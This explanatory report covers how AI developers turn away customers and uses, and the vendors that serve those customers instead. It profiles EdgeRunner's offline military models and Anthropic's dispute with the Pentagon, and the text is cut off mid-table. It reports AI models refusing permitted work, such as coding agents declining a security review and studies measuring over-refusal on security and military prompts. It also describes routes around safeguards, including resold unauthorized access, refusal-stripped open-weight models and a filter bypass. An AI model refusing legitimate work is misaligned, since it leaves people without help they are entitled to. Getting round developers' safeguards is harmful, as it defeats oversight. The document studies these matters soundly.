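# Firms That Serve Customers Large AI Developers Turn Away

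## How AI developers turn customers away and who serves them instead

Large AI developers, the companies that train the leading general-purpose models and sell access to them, refuse some customers and some uses. For example, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit real-money gambling, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits erotic chat. Anthropic also declines to sell to companies under Chinese control. Customers who are turned away can go to other firms, which use models anyone can download, their own models, or a large developer's model on special terms. Some of this business is plainly risky, but much of it starts with harmless requests.

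Andrew Ng, who runs the education company DeepLearning.AI, made such a request in the second half of 2026. Ng's team had just released OpenWorker, an open-source agent that does office work such as writing documents and updating calendars, and wanted to check it for security holes. According to Ng's *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, the team first used two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex mapped the ways an attacker might get in, then refused to continue. Claude Code offered to continue only on a less capable model. Ng could think of no security benefit in refusing to help people check their own code. The team finished the review with GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, two downloadable Chinese models.

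The team could instead have accepted the weaker model, hired a security firm, or applied for verified access, in which a developer loosens its safeguards for applicants whose identity and purpose it has checked. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes how Helton hit a similar block, applied to Anthropic and was approved a few days later. Verified access would have helped Ng's team only partly, because until October 2026 Anthropic's program covered its Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable.

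Ng's team, which turned to Chinese models after the refusal, could also have waited a few months. Anthropic wrote in its documentation for the next version, Fable 5.1, that the model would let users at every level of access, including the general public, search source code for vulnerabilities.

### Five ways to turn a customer away

The plainest way developers turn customers away is by contract. A developer's usage policy is the part of the contract that sets out what customers may not use its models for, and the developer can suspend or close the account of a customer it catches breaking it. These bans mostly apply to uses rather than industries. Anthropic says its policy does not exclude any industry, so an arms manufacturer could run its payroll on Claude but could not use it to write fire-control software. OpenAI, by contrast, requires its own review and approval before anyone uses its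 services for national security, intelligence or police work.

A customer with a valid account can still have a request turned away. The model may answer with a refusal, a statement that it will not help for reasons of safety or policy. It may instead give a deflection, a reply that avoids the question, for example with generic advice. An inexperienced user can mistake a deflection for the best the model can do. A real-time safeguard, which is a filter around the model, may also block or limit the request or the reply. Anthropic builds its filters from classifiers, which *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes as small AI systems that flag risky requests. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, an older and less capable model takes over the conversation, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

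Anthropic said in its June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it had tuned the filters conservatively and that they would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The blocks were spread unevenly across users. According to Constantin, nearly all biology questions triggered a fallback at launch, so a biology teacher would have seen one on almost every question, while a novelist might never have seen any.

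A developer can also restrict a model to selected users. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 organizations access to its Claude Mythos Preview, saying the model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for wide release. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's approach that month, which admitted more people but required stricter identity checks for each tier of stronger tools. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its two top models of November are the same model underneath. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology filters, while organizations in those two fields can apply for Mythos.

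Developers turn some people away because of where they are, regardless of what they ask. They publish lists of countries where their models may be used, and any place not on the list is an unsupported region. In September 2025, Anthropic extended this restriction to ownership. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* bars any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever that company operates. Governments can also impose wider exclusions. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide a few days after releasing it, in response to US export controls. The model was back by the start of July with a new classifier. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that, in over 99% of cases, the classifier blocks the bypass technique that led to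 the controls.

Last, a developer can limit where its model runs. OpenAI's contract for the Pentagon's classified networks allows the use of its models only through a cloud connection. In Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI*, OpenAI's national security lead, Katrina Mulligan, explains that this keeps the models out of autonomous weapons, which have to run their models on board. The limit also shuts out a soldier who has lost radio contact and only wants to look something up, though no clause in a usage policy mentions that case.

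### From developer to end customer

Several of these restrictions depend on who the customer is, but the person using the model may be three contracts away from the developer. The models of OpenAI and Anthropic are hosted models, which run on their provider's computers and are reached over a network, so the provider can monitor use and cut it off. Customers can buy directly from the developer, but many buy through a cloud provider, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which offers the model alongside its other computing services. The buyer is often an integrator, a firm that uses a model, usually one made by someone else, to build a product or service for its own customers, who are last in the chain of contracts.

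NopSec, which helps other companies manage security flaws, is one such integrator. It announced that Anthropic had accepted it into the verified access program through two Amazon services, and presented this as a benefit to its customers. The chain runs from Anthropic through Amazon to NopSec, and then to NopSec's customers.

AI developers' rules reach indirect customers through terms that each seller must impose on the next buyer. Anthropic applies its usage policy to people who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorized resellers, and to the end users of products that use Claude. Developers' filters affect indirect customers too. When a filter blocks a request in an integrator's product, it interrupts the integrator's customer, who may not know which model the product uses.

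Each link can also add its own obstacle. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, which Anthropic normally requires for verified access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the program is for now open on Bedrock only to organizations with an exemption from data retention, the storing of their requests for later review. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also lists who the work is ultimately for among the reasons for turning an applicant away, with more caution toward firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

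### Five routes for a vendor

A firm that wants to serve a turned-away customer can ask the developer for an exception. OpenAI grants these case by case to named partners, and Anthropic tailors some contracts for governments. Anthropic also has a standing procedure for security vendors, separate from the approval a firm needs for work on its own systems. It at first took applications only for what it calls managed services, in which the vendor's staff operate the model and the customer receives only finished work, such as a report or repaired code. It later also accepted applications for constrained products, which customers can use without directing the model or seeing its raw output. It still has no path to approval for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. OpenAI's terms from the period of its GPT-5.5 model were stricter and barred participants in its Trusted Access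 for Cyber program from reselling the access, embedding it in products or extending it to customers in any form.

Many vendors need no exception, because developers' ordinary terms already allow what the vendors' customers want. Anthropic lets anyone use its general models to review code, patch known issues and sort security alerts, and OpenAI does not require prior approval just for building one of its models into an application. A vendor can add data, a workflow and an interface and sell the result, but if the model refuses a task, the vendor cannot fix that.

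Open-weight models remove that problem because a firm can download their trained parameters, the numbers that determine their behavior, and run and alter them without the developer's involvement. The download does not include filters that ran on the developer's servers. For *Toward a safer future* (2026), a comparison of how models handle harmful and harmless requests, Artificial Analysis tested hosted models through their developers' own services and open-weight models on local machines with no filter, to imitate what a motivated person could do. Some vendors sell models on the promise that they will not refuse requests. In *Use Case · Cybersecurity*, Abliteration.ai offers security teams an "unrestricted model" with an audit trail for their lawyers. Other vendors adapt open-weight models for places the large developers do not reach, such as classified networks.

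Training its own model costs a vendor more and gives it the most control. Smack Technologies, a startup with a former Marine special operator among its founders, raised $32 million for what it calls a frontier lab for national security. Co-founder Andrew Markoff told Defense One that Smack trains on combat-relevant data, and argued that models like Claude cannot do the detailed calculations of time and space needed to plan an operation. If he is right, Smack would have customers even without Anthropic's refusals.

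The remaining route is unauthorized access, in which a go-between connects to a hosted model in breach of its terms and resells the connection. The University of Georgia's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* describes how Chinese users try to evade Anthropic, which bans accounts it suspects people in China of controlling. Users there report sudden suspensions, so resold access may stop working without warning.

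| Route | Who can see how customers use the model | Who can stop the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Approved exception on a hosted model | The developer, which usually requires data retention | The developer, by narrowing or withdrawing the exception; the cloud provider, if there is one |
| Product on a hosted model within ordinary terms | The developer, through its monitoring and filters | The developer, by limiting or closing the account; the cloud provider, if there is one |
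| Open-weight model | The vendor, unless customers run the model themselves | A firm that rents the vendor its computers, or a government; the model's maker has no switch |
| Model of the vendor's own | The vendor, unless customers run the model themselves | A firm that rents the vendor its computers, or a government |
| Unauthorized access | The go-between; the developer sees requests but may not know whose they are | The developer, once it identifies the account |

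The table simplifies the case of hosted models, since a developer can review much less of a customer's past use if the customer is exempt from data retention. But the difference between hosted and downloaded models remains. A vendor that uses a hosted model depends on a developer that has already turned away the vendor's customers, while a vendor that uses an open-weight model does not, and follows only the safety practices it chooses or the law requires.

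### When a refusal makes a market

A developer's refusal to sell creates a lasting market only if customers will pay, a substitute is good enough for the job, and the developer does not later reverse its decision. This test is the report's own and applies to the cases that follow.

The best single figure for paying demand comes from Anthropic. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive put the effect of the 2025 ownership rule on revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Customers under Chinese control were evidently spending substantial sums, but we can't tell from this figure who received that money afterwards. Smack's $32 million is weaker evidence because it came from investors, who were betting on demand. Ng's team, despite its frustration, didn't buy from a specialist vendor and instead ran freely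 downloadable models in its own software.

How good a substitute must be depends on what the customer would otherwise have. Sherman Williams, an investor in defense startups, told Defense One that a model 85% as capable that works on a poor battlefield network beats GPT-5 in a data center the soldier cannot reach. Williams has money in such companies and gave no measurement to support the 85% figure, but his reasoning is sound and applies equally to refused requests. The gap in capability has also narrowed. Soni and Singh reported for Reuters in July 2026 that Chinese open models such as GLM-5.2 nearly rivaled those of OpenAI and Anthropic in coding and agent work, at lower cost. Switching still takes time, which matters in an emergency. When the model platform Hugging Face was refused help investigating a break-in that month, moving to GLM-5.2 delayed its response, according to Cisco Talos'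 *The safety penalty*.

Vendors have least control over whether the developer relents. Two months after Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that a revision had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. A startup founded in June to answer the health questions that Fable would not answer would have lost most of its reason to exist by August. A developer may relent only partly, though. The filter still covered dual-use work such as virology and toxicology after the revision, so a vendor serving virologists would have kept its customers.

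How a developer changes its refusals depends largely on why it refused. Developers turn some customers away because of what they do. Anthropic's policy prohibits erotic chat, so even a better filter would still block a company that sells it. Other customers ask for something harmless and are refused by mistake, which loses the developer a sale it wanted. Such mistakes can be common. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, a study of 2,390 real requests from a US college competition in defending computer networks, found that models refused requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, the routine work of closing off ways into a computer. Artificial Analysis scores models on harmless requests as well as harmful ones because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first.

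Some refusals are hard to classify as either mistaken or deliberate. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1's classifiers would keep blocking some benign uses because the company had chosen a wide safety margin, so these errors result from a deliberate policy. Security testers also have lawful reasons to ask for things that are dangerous in themselves, such as working attack code. In InternetUA's *ШІ все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian report on refusals in security work, Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group explains that testers can hardly confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. Verified access exists for these testers, but the report includes complaints that models answer inconsistently even after verification.

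Some customers would stay away even if every refusal ended. InternetUA cites Paolo Stagno, the technical director of Crowdfense, as saying that the company looks for vulnerabilities on local systems so that its findings never leave infrastructure it controls. An undisclosed flaw can be worth millions of dollars. This need for secrecy gives vendors a more durable market than refusals do, because a developer may change its filters at any time.

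## EdgeRunner AI and the questions soldiers ask

EdgeRunner AI, a startup in Seattle, supplies the US military with models that run on a soldier's own laptop, without an internet connection. Like Crowdfense, its customers want to keep their work on computers they control. They also need a model that keeps working after an enemy jams the network or destroys the data center. The company also argues that well-known models refuse too many of the questions soldiers ask. In March 2026 it published what it believes is the first measurement of such refusals. One of its own models did almost as badly as any in the test.

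### A model for the laptop

Chief executive Tyler Saltsman and chief operating officer Colton Malkerson founded EdgeRunner. Saltsman is a former Army officer who spent eight years in the Reserves and worked at Amazon Web Services and Stability AI, a maker of image generators. In FOX Business' *Former Army officer develops offline AI for military use*, Saltsman recalls spending 80% of the time as an officer on planning and paperwork, and says EdgeRunner's software can write operations orders, risk assessments and memos to generals. There is little reason for a commercial model to refuse most of these tasks.

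However, a hosted model cannot do any of this offline. Saltsman told FOX Business that US Special Operations Command was already using EdgeRunner's software on an overseas deployment and liked that it never needs a connection. EdgeRunner compresses open-weight models to fit on small devices and fine-tunes them, or trains them further, on military material. Saltsman said this material included field manuals and military history, as well as Greek mythology, the samurai's Bushido code and the principles of Jesus Christ. The company wanted a model that reflects the culture of American soldiers, which a developer selling worldwide has little reason to build.

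EdgeRunner has since gained more customers. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) reports contracts and research agreements with Special Operations Command and with the Army school that trains special forces. EdgeRunner was also working with the Navy to put its software on submarines and warships, and with Lockheed Martin on an Army command system. In June 2026, the Polish technology site Spider's Web reported that the software had gained access to classified US military data (*Wpuścili AI do tajnych danych armii. Ma działać nawet pod ostrzałem*, 2026). That November, EdgeRunner partnered with the computer maker HP, according to Chapados's *This futuristic tech company is militarizing the PC* (2026).

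The amount these customers pay is less clear. Under a cooperative research agreement, the government can contribute staff and equipment but not money. The clearest figures are for money raised from investors. GeekWire reported a $12 million funding round, which EdgeRunner AI says brought its total to $17.5 million. For comparison, the Pentagon's 2025 agreement with OpenAI alone was worth up to $200 million.

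### The 221 prompts

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models and three of EdgeRunner's own military models on 221 prompts that US Army veterans wrote without help from AI. The prompts' main author had served 20 years in the Special Forces. Each prompt had to be realistic, represent a fairly common kind of question, and be one that a current model was likely to refuse.

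Software first searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't" or "I'm unable" and counted replies without any as answers. A second model then read the remaining replies and classed each as a refusal, a deflection or, in a few cases, an admission that the tested model lacked the knowledge. The team counted blank replies separately because they presumably came from real-time safeguards, which a developer could remove for a military customer more easily than it could retrain the model.

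When the team relied on a judge model alone, the violent content of some full answers triggered the judge's safety training, and it marked those answers as refusals. Searching for listed phrases solved this problem, but a vague reply that contains none of them counts as an answer. The study also did not check whether answers were correct, so the answer rates may be too high. Three judge models agreed with one another in at least 98.6% of cases, but the team has not yet checked their accuracy against replies labeled by people.

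| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| EdgeRunner Medium | 63.7% | 33.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0% | 96.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

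DeepSeek R1 answered about 147 of the 221 prompts, the most of any public model. EdgeRunner's 20B model answered about 7. These counts are approximate because the published rates seem to be averages over several runs, as some are lower than one prompt in 221.

The public models differ enough to matter to a buyer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered eleven times as many prompts as GPT 5.2, and might have answered more without its filters, since about one reply in eight came back blank. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% of the prompts with its reasoning mode off and only 16.6% with it on. DeepSeek R1 is an unlikely choice for the US military despite its score, because it is Chinese.

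The study's highest refusal rate was 98.2%, from one model, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, on questions that the veterans had chosen because a model would probably refuse them. Press coverage has inflated this result. Defense One wrote that agents built on the best-known models reject military commanders' commands "some 98 percent of the time".

### Why a military model refused military questions

EdgeRunner 20B did no better than OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b because it is gpt-oss-20b with more training. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and a larger version as open-weight models. CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) notes strong interest in both from the military and its contractors, who wanted secure AI they could run offline and customize. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-20b to refuse certain requests before releasing it, so the downloaded model refused them too.

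After EdgeRunner's training, the model knew more about the Army but refused almost exactly as often as before. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company turned military documents and websites into 1.6 million pairs of questions and answers and trained the model on them. To add knowledge without damaging what the model could already do, the team changed its parameters only slightly at each step. They found almost no loss on public tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following. This cautious training apparently preserved the model's habit of refusing too.

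EdgeRunner Medium supports this explanation. The company fine-tuned it from Mistral Small 3.2, a French open-weight model, and it answered 63.7% of the prompts. The study did not test Mistral Small itself, so the original model may already have been more willing to answer, or EdgeRunner's training may have made it more willing.

This fits poorly with the company's sales pitch. In 2025 Saltsman told FOX Business that ChatGPT would refuse the prompts EdgeRunner's users ask, which made it "unusable for the military". To its credit, EdgeRunner later published its own test results, which showed that its 20B model would have refused most such prompts too.

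### Parity with GPT-5

In October 2025, EdgeRunner announced that its 20B model matched GPT-5, then one of the strongest hosted models, on military tasks. The claim rests on four sets of questions: 180 on infantry and other combat roles, 446 on battlefield medicine, 142 on cyber operations and 5,000 on general military knowledge. A judge model graded the replies against reference answers. FitzGerald and colleagues compared the two models on each set at three levels of reasoning effort, making 12 comparisons. EdgeRunner 20B won three, lost two and tied seven.

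A tie here means that the difference was too small, given the number of questions, to rule out chance. On the three smaller sets, even large gaps could count as ties. At medium effort, EdgeRunner 20B tied with GPT-5 despite making 39% more errors on cyber operations and 32% more on battlefield medicine. At high effort, the medical gap grew large enough to count as a loss. The most reliable evidence comes from the set of 5,000 questions, where EdgeRunner's model made about 5% fewer errors than GPT-5 at medium and high effort and about 5% more at low effort. The paper reports only relative errors, so a reader cannot tell whether both models were excellent or both were poor.

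Even so, this is a good result for a model that fits on a laptop. At least for looking up doctrine, the model meets the earlier condition that a substitute must be good enough for the job, though an Army medic would have reason to be more careful about relying on it.

These tests also hint that refusals seldom interfere with ordinary military work. Developers can remove refusals from open-weight models, and the study's remaining military model, a version of EdgeRunner 20B altered in this way, answered 69.5% of the 221 prompts. Yet its scores on the company's other military tests, which cover medicine, logistics, vehicle maintenance and doctrine, fell by 2% on average. If the original model had been refusing many of those questions, the altered one should have gained points, so refusals were apparently rare on questions that were not chosen to provoke them.

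### A test with almost no refusals

In May 2026, Johns, Jin and colleagues at Virginia Tech found much the same in *ARMOR 2025*. They gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions based on the US law of war manual, the military's ethics regulation and the rules of engagement, which set out when and how troops may use force. The models had to pick A, B or C, and any other reply counted as a refusal. Fifteen models refused no questions. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused the most, with 9 refusals, or 1.7%.

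GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7% of EdgeRunner's prompts and none of ARMOR's questions. DeepSeek R1, the public model that answered most of EdgeRunner's prompts, refused seven of ARMOR's questions, the second-highest number of any model tested.

Much of the gap comes from how each team chose its questions. EdgeRunner's veterans looked for prompts that models would probably refuse. The Virginia Tech team screened its questions by hand to avoid violence, so that keyword filters would not distort the results. One sample question still involves an attack expected to kill 15 civilians, but it asks only which rule limits the attack.

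The question format also matters. Picking the correct statement of a rule from three options reveals almost nothing harmful, whereas answering an open question may require a model to write out a method or plan. Claude, GPT and Gemini models drafted ARMOR's questions from the military texts, but in EdgeRunner's data, models were not consistently more likely to answer questions written by a model. When EdgeRunner's team had three models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' prompts, GPT 5.2's answer rate rose from 4.2% to 15.9%. On another 1,047 prompts, which gpt-oss-120b wrote from a list of military topics, GPT 5.2's rate fell to 2.1%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell from 46.6% to 11.7%.

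The two studies are therefore compatible, and neither gives the share of a soldier's everyday questions that a model would refuse. EdgeRunner employs all 20 people who wrote its study and sells an alternative to most of the models they graded, so it has a commercial interest in the results. Johns and colleagues are academics with funding from the Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation. EdgeRunner's interest does not make its numbers wrong, but it is a reason to read them as the rate for a hand-picked set of difficult prompts, especially since the 221 prompts remain private and outsiders cannot judge how common such questions are.

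Johns and colleagues point out that even rare refusals tend to fall on serious matters, such as when troops may open fire or how they must treat detainees, and that a refusal leaves the soldier to decide without help. But in their results wrong answers were far more common. GPT-5 Mini refused nothing and still scored only 94.3%, and Mistral 7B, a model small enough for a laptop, scored 81.1%. A confident misstatement of the rules on opening fire is also harder for a soldier to notice than a refusal.

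### What a better measurement would need

Newer models have replaced nearly all of those in EdgeRunner's study. Anthropic has gone from Claude 4.5 to Fable 5.2, and OpenAI had replaced GPT 5.2 well before the end of 2026. Because refusal rates varied so much between models of the same generation, the March figures are weak evidence about current ones.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the test. The newest defense benchmark, presented in *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026), measures knowledge of US military doctrine and defense news. Park, In and colleagues, who work at two Korean universities and the arms maker Hanwha Systems, also trained a defense model. They started from Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese open-weight model, and used publicly available US military documents, so others can evidently take EdgeRunner's approach. EdgeRunner released its latest model, EdgeRunner-Camo,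 in August 2026, and the announcement gives no refusal rate. Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate* relays the company's statement that the model makes up to 37% fewer errors on six new Army tests, which EdgeRunner and the Army created as part of the same project.

That project has the data for a much better study. The Army has its own chatbot, CamoGPT, which its Artificial Intelligence Integration Center began building in 2024. Its team had only about eight members, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence*. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that thousands of people use CamoGPT every day. To train EdgeRunner-Camo, the company and the Army analyzed 1.4 million CamoGPT conversations containing 17.7 million messages, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reports in *美國陸軍聯手 EdgeRunner AI 軍用 AI 模型錯誤率驟降近四成* (2026).

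Testing current models on a random sample of those messages would show how often they refuse soldiers' real questions. *Defensive Refusal Bias* did something similar with real requests from network defenders. The sample would miss questions that soldiers have learned not to ask a chatbot, so the measured refusal rate would probably be somewhat too low. It would still be far more useful to a military buyer than either existing figure.

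### The company's safety practices

EdgeRunner wants military models to answer every legitimate military question, and concludes that the best way to do this is to build one from scratch. In the study's impact statement, FitzGerald and colleagues say that such models should keep many of the behaviors learned in safety training, which usually covers areas such as harassment, sexual material, deception, the exposure of personal data and impersonation. They would remove only the behaviors that keep soldiers from carrying out a mission. They add that developers should keep these models away from children and protect the models with strong security.

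This leaves open who decides which questions are legitimate. In the study, the veterans who wrote the prompts decided, and the company vouches for all 221 prompts. The team did filter out requests for illegal activities from the 1,047 prompts that gpt-oss-120b wrote.

The most obvious limit for a military model would be the law of armed conflict, the international rules that forbid attacks on civilians, among other things. Rules of engagement are often narrower, because a commander can forbid an attack that the law would allow. The impact statement mentions neither. There is a case for keeping some refusals. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (2025) examines explicit refusals as a way to keep models within humanitarian law, and Johns and colleagues want models to distinguish lawful requests from prohibited ones. ARMOR could test EdgeRunner's models on the rules, but the Virginia Tech team did not test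 any of the company's models. A good score would not show that a model refuses unlawful orders, since it could identify an order as unlawful and still help to plan it.

EdgeRunner requires an email address from the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, or another government body before anyone can download its software (EdgeRunner AI, 2025). The program can log its use and export the record. WarClaw, an agent that EdgeRunner released in April 2026, searches databases, interprets intelligence reports and drafts briefings. Saltsman told Defense One that WarClaw cannot choose its own way to complete a task without the operator's permission. All of these descriptions come from the company, and the operator's permission is a weak safeguard when the operator asks for something unlawful.

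EdgeRunner keeps its military test sets private on grounds of national security, but invites any member of the US military or civil servant to request an audit of the data and methods. That is more than many vendors offer, and it lets the buyer check claims like parity with GPT-5, but the public has no such access. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), which criticizes the military's use of AI to choose targets without transparent testing, argues that the public should not have to trust companies' assurances. EdgeRunner's audit offer would not satisfy that demand, though most of its products have little to do with target selection.

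EdgeRunner's work is becoming more consequential as the company moves beyond documents. McDonald and Miller (2026), in *Battlefield robots open new front in innovation war with major US adversary*, report that EdgeRunner and the Army are building onboard AI that lets robots continue a mission after jamming cuts their connection. OpenAI's Pentagon contract keeps its models in the cloud, which rules out this kind of use.

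### Who could stop EdgeRunner, or replace it

OpenAI and Mistral cannot cut off models that EdgeRunner has already downloaded. Their licenses may set conditions, and arms-export law may restrict sales abroad. EdgeRunner cannot easily monitor a laptop that never connects to a network. The military, which is also the customer that wants fewer refusals, therefore has most of the control. It decides what software its people may install, can inspect the logs, and can end the contracts.

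The military has asked a large developer for the same thing. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that calls for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. OpenAI says it rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the final version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the clause, so the request is not in doubt. In the later agreement for classified networks, the section with the same heading is entirely blacked out.

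Soldiers can also use other models. By early 2026, an Army service gave its users access to more than 23 approved commercial models, DefenseScoop reports, so a soldier refused by one could try another. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported early Pentagon deployments of leading models tuned for military use. If those models refuse less often, EdgeRunner will lose one of its arguments at headquarters, where the network is good. Models that need the cloud will still be unavailable on a submarine or a battlefield where communications are jammed.

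## Military planning startups and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In March 2026 the Pentagon began removing Anthropic's models from its systems because the company would not let the military use them for two purposes. Anthropic lost a customer that had awarded it a two-year agreement in July 2025 worth up to $200 million. Most of the work seems to have gone to other large developers. Startups that build AI for planning military operations also gained, although most of what they sell is something Anthropic never refused to provide.

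### Two prohibited uses

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed history in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). She later ruled for Anthropic. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system finds and attacks targets by itself.

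Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban. Claude Gov's monitoring gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could see neither the prompts nor the scores. Developers of ordinary hosted models can alter them or shut them down, but Anthropic could do neither once the military had deployed a model.

In the fall of 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the military to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

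Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two bans on different grounds. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Better models could remove that objection. Only new law could remove his objection to surveillance, which was that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough.

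### How the relationship ended

The Pentagon also worried about depending on Anthropic. According to remarks by Undersecretary of War Emil Michael reported in Defense One, Anthropic officials called the defense contractor Palantir after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, to ask whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Michael said the Pentagon's leaders had "a whoa moment" when they realized they had no alternative if Anthropic shut off access. Lin examined what was apparently the same incident. The Pentagon's records did not show what the Anthropic executive had questioned, or that anyone had tried to stop the operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

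On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of the model. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was indispensable, and Lin later cited this against the government.

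Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even activity unrelated to the military. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, Associated Press).

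Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter the same day. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the military 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the ban to contractors' work for the Pentagon.

The removal ran slightly past its deadline at the start of September. On September 10, the Pentagon's technology chief said that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had been moved off Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). Vincent reported a day later that the rest was due to move by October.

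### Who should decide on military use

Both sides said they did not want the disputed uses. In February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The two sides disagreed over whether a supplier may write limits on these uses into its contract.

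The Pentagon's main argument is about who should control military operations. In a post quoted by MeriTalk, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that this control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Voters cannot remove Anthropic's leaders as they can a president.

The Pentagon also has a practical argument. The America First Policy Institute, a policy group that supports the Pentagon's position, objects to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). As an example, Michael told the courts that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. If that is accurate, the proposal was a poor one, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a company to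 return a call.

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said it had never objected to a particular operation. It claimed to know better than the Pentagon how its own models fail. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. That offer answers much of the complaint about a veto, because a customer that can leave does not need the supplier's permission. But leaving took the Pentagon more than six months, which is a long time to rely on a distrusted supplier during a war.

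Anthropic's point about surveillance seems the harder one for the Pentagon to answer. A clause allowing every lawful use doesn't protect against a use that is lawful only because Congress has not considered it. But a ban in one company's contract also does little to protect against such a use if the Pentagon can take the same work to a competitor.

### Two laws, two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on March 9. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, in an order reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. But on April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the designation made under the other law while it heard the case.

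Anthropic had told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges called this a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company, and were reluctant to manage the military's AI supply during a war. After the two decisions, the ban was much narrower than the one Hegseth had announced. Contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and other federal agencies could buy it.

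The final rulings also conflict, partly because the laws define the danger differently.

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
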